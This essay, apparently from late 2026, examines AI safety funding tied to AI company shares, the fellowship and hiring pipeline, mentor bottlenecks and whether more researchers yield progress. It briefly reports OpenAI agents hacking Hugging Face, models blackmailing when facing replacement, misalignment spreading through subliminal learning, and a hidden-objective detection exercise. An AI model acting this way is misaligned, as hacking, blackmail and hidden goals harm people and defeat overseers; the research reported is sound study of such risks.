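
In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Many people want this kind of independent check, but Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it increasingly depends on the value of the companies being checked.

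That value changes quickly. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Its shares then fell, and as the price went from about $95 to $87.64 over two trading days, the value of the company's and its employees' charitable commitments dropped from $156 billion to $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is more than twice the total 80,000 Hours thinks philanthropists had given to AI safety by mid-2026.

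Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company to the public benefit fund for each 50% rise in the company's value, starting from the listing price. The next addition would come at about $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November. At that price the fund would be worth about $148 billion, double its value on 23 November. A charity hoping for a grant from the fund therefore gains more than proportionally when Anthropic's value rises.

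One argument for funding safety work from AI company shares is that the funding tends to follow the danger. If AI advances quickly, share prices rise and safety work gets more money when it needs it most. If AI progress is disappointing, there is less money but also less danger. But share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic might lose customers to a less careful rival, or interest rates might rise, and the field would then have to dismiss researchers while AI was as risky as before. FTX's collapse left grantees without money even though it had nothing to do with AI safety.

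The objection that donors have a conflict of interest is harder to answer. A law that slowed AI development would probably make AI companies less valuable, so donors who own shares in them could lose billions by funding a campaign for it. The conflict could also influence grantees even if nobody threatens them. An evaluator about to publish an embarrassing report on Anthropic will know that many of the field's future donors own Anthropic shares. There is no good evidence yet that this has changed what anyone published, though self-censorship would be difficult to detect.

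Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it and its main funder now give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep a financial interest from influencing their AI policy work. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. This makes it more independent than most funders, but it also rules out what may soon be the largest source of money in the field.

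## Why applicants are rejected while employers cannot hire

In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a hiring manager at an AI safety organisation says it received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Yet METR, which evaluates AI models, was offering researchers up to $503,000 a year in summer 2026 and couldn't find enough of them. This is probably because many applicants would need training and supervision, while employers mostly look for people who can work alone or supervise others.

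### From a first course to a job

A newcomer usually starts with a short introductory course. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the 38 respondents, who all run AI safety organisations, recommended BlueDot's courses more often than any other preparation. Engineers can go on to ARENA, a four-to-five-week technical bootcamp in London that pays for travel, housing and meals.

The next step is usually a fellowship, a funded placement lasting weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls MATS the largest and best-known technical fellowship. It runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and pays $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing. Some fellows stay for another six to twelve months. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months.

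These places are hard to get. Larkin gives acceptance rates of 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's own fellowship, which received more than 2,000 applications, which implies roughly 30 places. A May 2026 EA Forum review of the field's hiring needs found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who finished every stage of the application.

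Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a first-hand account by an applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS rejected the applicant, who still advised others to put effort into the general form because they could reuse their answers for other programmes that ask similar questions.

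Acceptance rates make entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. The May 2026 review forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish a research fellowship that year. If programmes accept 5% of applications on average, the midpoint of 2,250 places implies 45,000 applications. If each person applies to five programmes, there are 9,000 applicants, and one in four gets a place. The acceptance rate and the number of applications per person are both guesses, but an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere must be well above the rate at any one programme.

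Finding a job after a fellowship may be the harder part. McAleese's counts and growth rates imply that the field grew from 1,100 people to about 1,500 in 15 months, or roughly 320 extra posts a year. Even a field three times that size, growing at the same rate, would add fewer than 1,000 a year. People who leave free up other posts, and some fellows return to degrees they had already started. Still, many of the 2,000 or more fellows who finish each year must end up looking outside the field or applying for another fellowship.

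### What fellows do next

MATS reports that 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, found a similar share among more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships.

These figures probably don't apply to the fellows of 2026. If 80% of 2,250 people entered AI safety, the field would gain 1,800 people in one year, more than its entire extrapolated size. MATS is also unusually prestigious, so shorter or remote programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows.

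Clay's data have other problems. He collected them quickly, partly with AI tools, and used his own judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety. They cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. He estimates that the data cover a third to a half of all alumni. If half of the missing alumni work in AI safety, the true share of alumni working in the field is 60% to 65%.

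More than 10% of the fellows in the dataset went on to another fellowship, and at the ERA and Talos Network programmes almost a third did. Clay doubts that this is very efficient. A second fellowship may be good for the person who gets it, but it uses a place that could have gone to someone who has never had one.

An accurate placement rate would still not show what a fellowship achieves, because some fellows would have entered the field without it. If 80 of every 100 fellows work in AI safety and 60 would have done so anyway, the programme added 20 people to the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no study of how many fellows would have entered anyway, and found that some programmes publish different placement figures on different pages. MATS has surveyed its alumni about what they think the programme did for them, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* notes that the 123 respondents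 are mostly engaged and successful alumni.

The best-documented route into a job is a fellowship run by the employer. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of its first group of fellows joined the company full-time and over 80% produced papers. The company had seen these people work for months, and an employer learns much more from that than from an interview.

### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about the kinds of people they needed. His main finding was a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can guide only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so an organisation with money for ten more researchers may have nobody to supervise them. Managers therefore hire people who need little supervision, which keeps out juniors who might have become supervisors themselves.

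It also leads them to rely on recommendations from people they know. Academic references don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship gives a mentor about three months to see how someone works, but interviewees thought this was often too short to tell whether a fellow can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, so that they could try out more people. Another suggestion was for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as speed, communication and the ability to choose promising research questions.

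Teichman's findings are his impressions of the interviews, not a count of vacancies. MATS chose the organisations, few of the interviews were about governance, and MATS has an interest in showing that training is useful. BlueDot has the same interest, and its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from more than ten hiring managers, who most wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running".

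The problem used to look more like a simple shortage of jobs. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an earlier account by someone who hired for the model evaluator Apollo Research, describes far more good applicants than jobs. Employers could hire only people who would be useful almost immediately, while firms in other industries expect to spend the first months training a new hire. More funding for jobs would have helped a great deal then, but it helps less if nobody can supervise the people who fill them.

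Organisations also need different people as they grow. In 2024 an earlier MATS study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, divided researchers and their colleagues into Connectors, who start new lines of research, Iterators, who run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Teams of fewer than ten wanted Iterators with some experience. Teams of 10 to 30 gave priority to Amplifiers as well. Research managers are one kind of Amplifier, and don't have to be great researchers. At MATS, they guide and coordinate the fellows so that promising ideas become finished projects.

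The shortage extends beyond research. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Grantmakers are scarce too. An AI safety organisation can hire an accountant from any industry, but the person who runs its fellowship needs to know the field. Candidates for senior operations jobs tend to have either long experience or a strong commitment to AI safety, but rarely both. One good head of operations could let an organisation take on several more researchers, yet most fellowships select for research skills, a complaint Clay made in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*.

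### How mentors limit growth

A simple model shows how a lack of mentors can hold back a field that has plenty of money and applicants. Call the number of mentors M, the places each offers a year p, the share of trainees who later become mentors s, and the share of mentors who stop each year d. Then

new mentors per year = M × p × s

and the number of mentors grows each year by

p × s − d

As an invented example, suppose there are 200 mentors with two places each, 10% of trainees become mentors the following year, and 5% of mentors stop. The mentors train 400 people, 40 of whom become mentors, while ten mentors stop. The net gain is 30 mentors, or 15% a year. Doubling the number of applicants would not change that growth rate, and neither would more money unless somebody used it to change the number of mentors, the places each one offers, the share of trainees who become mentors, or the share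 of mentors who stop.

| Change | Mentors after 4 years | Mentors after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 809 |
| Nobody stops mentoring | 415 | 1,238 |
| Each mentor offers three places instead of two | 488 | 1,863 |
| 15% of trainees become mentors instead of 10% | 488 | 1,863 |
| 100 experienced outsiders become mentors at the start | 525 | 1,214 |

Over ten years, offering a third place per mentor has the same effect as raising the share of trainees who become mentors from 10% to 15%, because the formula multiplies p by s. But mentors who take a third person have less time for each, and if the share fell from 10% to 6.7% as a result, the gain would disappear. Raising the share to 15% requires only five more trainees in every 100 to stay and learn to supervise, so it is probably the best way to raise the limit in the long run.

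Recruiting experienced outsiders helps more in the short run. It adds mentors immediately but doesn't change the growth rate, so options that grow faster overtake it after about five years. Someone who expects dangerous systems before then should prioritize recruiting people who can already supervise.

The model's assumption that trainees can become mentors after one year is optimistic. If they needed four years, long-run growth would fall from 15% to about 10%.

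Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the average mentor has little more than one fellow at a time. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. It may have thought the others weren't good enough, or it may have lacked the staff and desks to host more fellows. Either way, people willing to mentor a fellow for three months seem easier to find than people willing to take a permanent job managing researchers.

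### Choosing among hundreds of applicants

Interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* gave review times ranging from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes for a candidate. Reviewing 670 applications would take less than six hours at 30 seconds each and 56 hours at five minutes each. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. If there is only one post, at least 19 of them will be rejected, however well the employer chooses.

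Employers also choose wrongly, because even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with how well people do the job. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, both scores and ability follow a bell curve, and a fellowship accepts the 3% of applicants with the highest scores. It will then accept only about 20% of the applicants whose ability is in the top 3%, though a lottery would accept just 3% of them. A strong candidate should therefore expect several rejections, and some will give up before anyone accepts them.

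Programmes could lose fewer of these people by sharing what they learn. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct rejected candidates to other opportunities. Programmes could go further by letting applicants who narrowly miss a place at one skip to the interview stage at another.

AI safety employers often don't know how to assess the records of experienced professionals. A product manager with ten years' experience was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Several people told a commenter with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid for the field. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders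 and a work trial.

People on the employers' side described some of the same faults in hiring as people struggling to get hired, who have an obvious reason to criticise it. Five of those on the employers' side mentioned questions about candidates' values, such as which events they had attended, that mostly tested whether someone knew the AI safety community. Of the 18 professionals interviewed, seven came to feel they couldn't keep trying, and five put their effort into their own projects.

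New routes for senior people are opening, though they are small. The MATS Residency pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own work for six to 24 months, and will take up to 30 people a year. Even if every resident became a mentor, the program would need more than three years to supply the 100 outsiders in the model. Larkin also lists an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

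### Employers with money and vacancies

Unlike most small organisations, METR has money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger and could raise the funds, but that there weren't enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, puts METR's staff at 35, only four more than McAleese counted a year earlier. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said that the shortage limited which questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

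METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advert offered $285,548 to $503,116. A later advert for a cyberattack investigator offered up to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a post very critical of METR. Candidates may have to pass a coding test, take-home work tests, interviews and a trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and trials, according to its *Careers* page.

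These salaries are close to those at AI companies but come without shares. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more company employees might join if governments or the industry set clear rules for evaluation, and he thought the field could then grow very quickly. Benton, a senior safety researcher, made the move in September, before such rules were in place.

The UK AI Security Institute's best-paid research jobs in 2025 offered less than METR's lowest advertised salary. Some public-sector jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, which rules out many people before anyone considers their ability.

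Demand for evaluators rose sharply in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access to the company, so that it could assess risks Anthropic can't discuss fully in public. The team has six people, and sending one that size to each of six companies would take 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in August. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Different companies are therefore drawing on the same few groups.

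New laws will add to the demand. In July Illinois passed a law requiring audits of whether AI developers keep their own safety promises. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the profession the law relies on doesn't exist yet. A Massachusetts bill would go further, requiring yearly audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people are qualified for a system that demanding. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

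Auditors have an additional difficulty when hiring. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, so an auditor has to either persuade former company staff to give up their shares or train someone who never had any.

Nat Purser, who works on audit standards at the non-profit AVERI, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one. Government could help manage the transition by doing some of the work at first. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a bill in Congress that takes this approach.

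### Are the standards too high?

A rival explanation is that enough capable people apply but employers are too cautious to hire them. Some of the evidence fits. Interviewees described organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and several fellowships with low acceptance rates still left places unfilled. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that employers there accept occasional bad hires and worry more about empty posts.

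Whether it pays to wait depends on how long the wait is and how much damage a bad hire does. Suppose an employer planning for the next two years can hire someone now who has a 60% chance of working out, or keep looking for someone with an 80% chance. A good hire adds one unit of value a month. A bad one costs one unit a month for six months and then leaves, and nobody replaces them. Hiring now is worth

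0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 6 = 12

and hiring after w months is worth

0.8 × (24 − w) − 0.2 × 6

The two are equal when w is 7.5 months. In this example a three-month search for a better candidate is worthwhile, but an eight-month search isn't. If a bad hire sets the employer back three units a month instead of one, a search of up to 10.5 months is worthwhile. A bad hire may well do that much damage in a small team, because they take up the time of the only person able to supervise.

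Employers also have good reasons to test people. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled. A recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. These stories support high standards for the work itself, but suggest that employers who filter by CV first are rejecting some of the people they want.

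People in the field disagree about whether standards have risen. MATS says its fellows have become more able each year, judging by mentors' ratings, coding tests and the jobs they get. Someone who hires for Lightcone, another organisation in the field, thinks the typical fellow has become worse, because many are good at machine learning but have thought little about why AI might be catastrophic. MATS disputes this. A programme can raise its standard for technical skill while lowering its standard for how well fellows understand the risks.

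Excessive caution by employers probably explains some of the empty posts in operations and policy. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough for these roles. Caution explains less in technical research, since lower standards there would bring in people whom nobody has time to supervise. A fellowship could test this by accepting some applicants from just below its usual cut-off and comparing them, a year or two later, with those just above it. If the two groups did equally well, the programme could safely accept more people, provided it had mentors for them.

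## Whether more researchers would mean more progress

More mentors or lower hiring standards would make the field bigger, but that would make AI safer only if the new researchers did useful work. A newcomer has to choose a question that matters, answer it correctly and convince others of the answer, and then a developer has to use it. People who expect little from growth mostly think that newcomers choose the wrong questions, or that nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones.

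### Work that divides easily

In some safety work, output grows almost in proportion to staff. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a new AI model takes six people two months, or one person-year. Evaluating 20 new models a year then takes 20 people, and each additional evaluator adds one more model a year until every new model is covered. But evaluators mostly find faults, and somebody else has to work out how to fix them.

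Experiments can also be split among many teams if they don't depend on one another. Thirty small teams could test 30 ways of detecting a hidden goal in a model at once, while ten teams would need three rounds. The time saved matters if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years. Extra teams help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

The field seems to have plenty left to try. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 kinds of technical research on AI reliability and security. All but one of the experts gave at least one area 4 or more out of 5 for both importance and tractability. A high tractability score meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. At $400,000 a year for each post, $10 million pays for 12 or 13 people for two years. If half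 of the 105 areas could each take on that many, that would add about 650 researchers and double the number McAleese counted in technical work.

The near-unanimity is less impressive than it sounds because the survey team mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area. Many of them were therefore rating their own specialty, and few researchers think their own specialty is a dead end. Some of the highest averages come from only three or four ratings. Eight areas also scored high on importance but low on tractability at that budget, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. The experts saw the most room for quick progress in evaluation and monitoring, which may not be the hardest part of the problem.

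Adding people also adds coordination work. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

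Communication between researchers is a small problem in AI safety because most people work in small, separate groups. Ten teams of ten contain only 450 pairs, plus 45 more if the team leaders all talk to one another. However, two separate teams may run the same experiment without knowing it. Training is the more serious problem, since people who can supervise are already scarce.

### What newcomers have found since 2025

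Some of the best-known safety results of 2025 came from fellowship projects. In one, Anthropic's fellows helped test how AI models behave as agents when they face replacement or a conflict between goals. Models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, so the problem was not specific to one company's training methods. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few harmless options, the results don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

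Another group of Anthropic's fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate number sequences unrelated to owls. A "student" model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data rigorously. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. The finding is useful because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and might otherwise assume that removing the objectionable passages is enough.

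Newcomers can also speed up work that others began. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A few months later Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in a MATS project, produced the same effect in models with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, so researchers with hardly any money could study it.

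These are the successes, and a typical newcomer produces much less. Apart Research has received more than 1,700 projects from its weekend research sprints and lists more than 60 publications. Even if every publication had started at a sprint, that would be about one for every 28 projects, though it takes only a weekend to find out that an idea doesn't work. People who stay longer publish more. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of the fellows who continued after the main programme published a paper, a forum post or code. A conference accepted the work of 57% of those, or about 43% of all the fellows who continued.

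The Anthropic and MATS fellows had experienced mentors, who often supply the idea for a project. The fellows' results are good evidence that a senior researcher can get more done with several fellows than alone, but we can learn little from them about what the fellows would have achieved without supervision.

### Headcount and progress in other sciences

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth that research produced with the number of researchers it took, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per unit of research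 had fallen by a factor of 41.

It is tempting to conclude that another researcher hardly matters, but that doesn't follow. In the basic version of their model,

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology (such as the density of chips), S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. At any given moment, doubling S doubles the speed of progress. The cost comes later, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

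Over a long period, A grows roughly in line with the total number of researcher-years raised to the power 1/β. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that β is about 0.2 for chips, so doubling all the research ever done would multiply density by about 32 (2⁵). They estimate that it is about 3 for the whole economy, so doubling all the research would raise productivity by only about a quarter. If we measure progress in doublings, returns are logarithmic in both cases, but they are much higher for chips. Nobody knows which case alignment resembles, because researchers don't have a measure of progress in alignment, comparable to density for chips, from which to estimate β.

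The model also assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), a study of 1.8 billion citations, Johan Chu and James Evans found signs that they do. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations, and when it produced 100,000 a year, they received 16.7%. Chu and Evans think that people who can't keep up with new papers fall back on well-known ones, which makes it hard for new ideas to get noticed. Citations measure attention rather than progress, though, and AI safety reaches 10,000 papers a year only on ETO's very broad definition.

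Sudden migrations of scientists are a closer test of what happens when a field gains people. Hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians working on the same topics then published less, and found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased total output. The number of university posts and journal pages hadn't grown to match. But Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) estimated that after Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields, mostly because the refugees drew new people into those fields.

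AI safety is adding jobs quickly, so the chemists are the better comparison on that point. But the migrants in both cases were largely trained scientists, many of them outstanding, who brought knowledge that the Americans lacked. That makes them comparable to a senior cryptographer who moves into AI safety, but not to a graduate who has just finished an introductory course, at least for the graduate's first few years.

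### A few exceptional people

Yudkowsky thinks the field could grow enormously without making progress. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that nearly everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, because the problems that matter are out of their reach. The field, he wrote, "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress". He therefore expected another billion dollars to produce mostly noise and drown out what little progress anyone was making. He didn't think money could buy the right people either, because celebrated scientists made their names in fields with quick experimental feedback and may be no better than anyone else without it.

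In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024), John Wentworth described how this could happen without anybody being dishonest. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his account, newcomers who attack the hard part of the problem get stuck, and they leave or change topic. Those who choose something easier get results, win grants and train the next group. So the field can grow every year while drifting further from the problem. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of physics postdocs instead.

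The selection he describes probably does occur, since every field rewards people who finish things. Whether it does harm depends on whether the easier work eventually leads to the hard part. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, thinks a lot of it does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small versions of the failures they fear and test remedies. This is ordinary research and development, which plenty of people can do.

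Researchers have since found ways to check some of their results. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Because the organisers knew the right answer, they could tell which methods worked. Yudkowsky had said the field lacked this kind of check. However, it works only for faults that people know how to plant. A fault that arises by itself in a system cleverer than its examiners might be much harder to find, and no experiment on current models can rule that out.

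The field still lacks a common standard on larger questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 and found no consensus on what mistakes the field had made. Some thought the field relied too much on theoretical argument, and others saw too little independent thinking. None of the 17 came from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, so the full range of opinion would have been wider.

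Even if progress depends on exceptional people, that may be a reason to recruit more widely. Suppose one recruit in 1,000 is capable of a breakthrough and nobody can tell in advance which one. A field of 600 has a 45% chance of containing at least one such person (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰), and a field of 6,000 has a 99.8% chance. The calculation assumes that recruits are a random sample, which is too optimistic if the most capable people were also the first to take an interest. It also assumes that somebody notices the breakthrough. Yudkowsky's worry about noise concerns this second assumption, which becomes less safe as the field grows.

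Relying on a few leaders also has a drawback. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened in the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died early. Collaborators of those who died published less in the field, while outsiders published more and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leaders while they were alive.

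### Crowding into topics that are easy to publish

A newcomer with 12 weeks and no publications has good reason to avoid the hardest questions. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle at the end of the programme. A small improvement to a familiar method will probably yield a paper by the deadline, while an attempt at something fundamental will probably leave the newcomer with nothing to show an employer.

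Fellowships also influence what new researchers work on through the projects they offer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected the publicly listed projects and mentors' research streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each one with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for such positions, mostly without success, reasoned that each project reflects a senior researcher's judgement that a topic is worth pursuing, so the combined list shows which topics the field is training its next researchers to work on.

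Counting fellowship projects by theme is a sensible way to look for crowding, because today's projects influence what people specialise in for years. But projects differ greatly in size. SPAR listed 137 for spring 2026, many of them part-time, and a simple count would give each the same weight as a full-time place at MATS. Themes also overlap. SPAR filed one project, on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

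Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers step by step, is the usual example of a crowded topic. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS planned to move its research away from "such a large interpretability dominance". Some areas within the topic are also more crowded than others. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page from a catalogue of technical safety research, lists 44 papers on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. It lists 12 on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data and only three on checking whether a model really carries out a proposed algorithm.

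Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams working on sparse coding, then got negative results with the method on practical tasks and made it a lower priority, in a report listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A much simpler technique had done better at detecting harmful requests. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, explained that it now judges its methods by "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for the problems it expects later.

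With hindsight, fewer people should have worked on sparse coding until somebody had compared it with simpler methods. But the newcomers who chose mechanistic interpretability were following the best advice available, not just chasing easy papers, since it was one of the directions that most excited the experts McLean interviewed. O'Brien and colleagues warn that new entrants may crowd into whatever approach is currently popular. Better advice can't entirely prevent this, because the advisers usually favour that approach too.

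### Ambition and opportunity cost

In May 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the median AI safety researcher "were much more ambitious" in choosing problems. He thought jobs and funding rewarded caution, and he thanked people who had taken on ambitious projects that failed. In later replies he gave examples of ambitious work he valued, including some interpretability, the theory of deep learning, mathematical work on the nature of agents, and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that resembles the human brain. He guessed that Byrnes could earn ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company.

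Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he was glad people had attempted the Alignment Research Center's ambitious theoretical work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people who went into it could have done something better. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He wished researchers had adopted the pragmatic approach sooner, or had been much more careful about claiming progress towards their larger goals.

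Both men have a stake in the argument, since Braun's research is in interpretability and Redwood is known for AI control. They also disagree less than they appear to. Braun considers applying sparse coding to a new problem, or improving it slightly, to be incremental work, so many of the papers Shlegeris would regard as a waste of talent are ones Braun would call unambitious. They do disagree about the original goal of fully understanding a model. Braun thinks some attempts at it were worth making even if they failed, while Shlegeris thinks the field put too much into them.

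Neither offered an estimate of what interpretability researchers would have achieved elsewhere, though the dispute depends on it. Shlegeris's case is stronger for people who would have gone into control or evaluation, where there was useful work to do. It is weaker for people who joined the field only because interpretability fascinated them, since they might otherwise have done no safety work at all.

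Braun didn't blame grantmakers. He acknowledged that it is very hard to judge proposals that have no short-term milestones and often come from people without an obvious record, and he said Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying. He also encouraged narrow projects, especially for new researchers, as long as the researchers know why they are doing them. Larkin says the MATS Residency now has a track for longer independent projects.

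### Moving 100 researchers or adding 100

An invented example shows how much the choice of topic can matter. Suppose 500 people work on topic A and 50 on an equally important topic B, and returns in each are logarithmic. The last column gives the gain in progress in units of k, a constant for how tractable a topic is.

| Change | People on A | People on B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 newcomers join A | 600 | 50 | 0.18 |
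| 100 newcomers spread out in proportion | 591 | 59 | 0.33 |
| 100 people move from A to B | 400 | 150 | 0.88 |
| 100 newcomers join B | 500 | 150 | 1.10 |

Moving 100 people from A to B achieves almost five times as much as adding 100 to A, the crowded topic, and requires no extra salaries. It also achieves more than adding 100 people who divide between the topics as existing researchers do. Sending the newcomers to B is better still, because A then loses nobody. It is also easier in practice, since newcomers have less expertise to abandon than people who have spent years on A.

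The result depends heavily on assuming that A and B are equally important. If work on B is worth less than about 37% as much as work on A, adding 100 people to A is better than moving 100 to B. Below about 20%, the move does harm. Some topics may have only 50 people because those who looked into them found little to do. The result also depends on the people who move being good at the new work.

The same reasoning applies to moves out of technical research. Leaders at the 2026 summit ranked advocacy and policy well above technical safety as areas needing more resources. If they are right, persuading 100 researchers to advise governments might do more good than training 100 more. But no one can move researchers around like this. Mentors and funders influence what researchers work on mainly through the projects they offer, so a fellowship could reduce crowding by reserving some places for topics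 with few researchers and recruiting mentors for those topics first.

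## Whether safety research also speeds up AI

Recruiting more safety researchers could backfire if their results, or the researchers themselves, help companies build more capable models sooner. Critics say this has already happened with the training method that made ChatGPT usable.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

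Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He expected simple versions to run into trouble with very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge what such systems do. He hoped that building a basic version would get others to work on fixing it.

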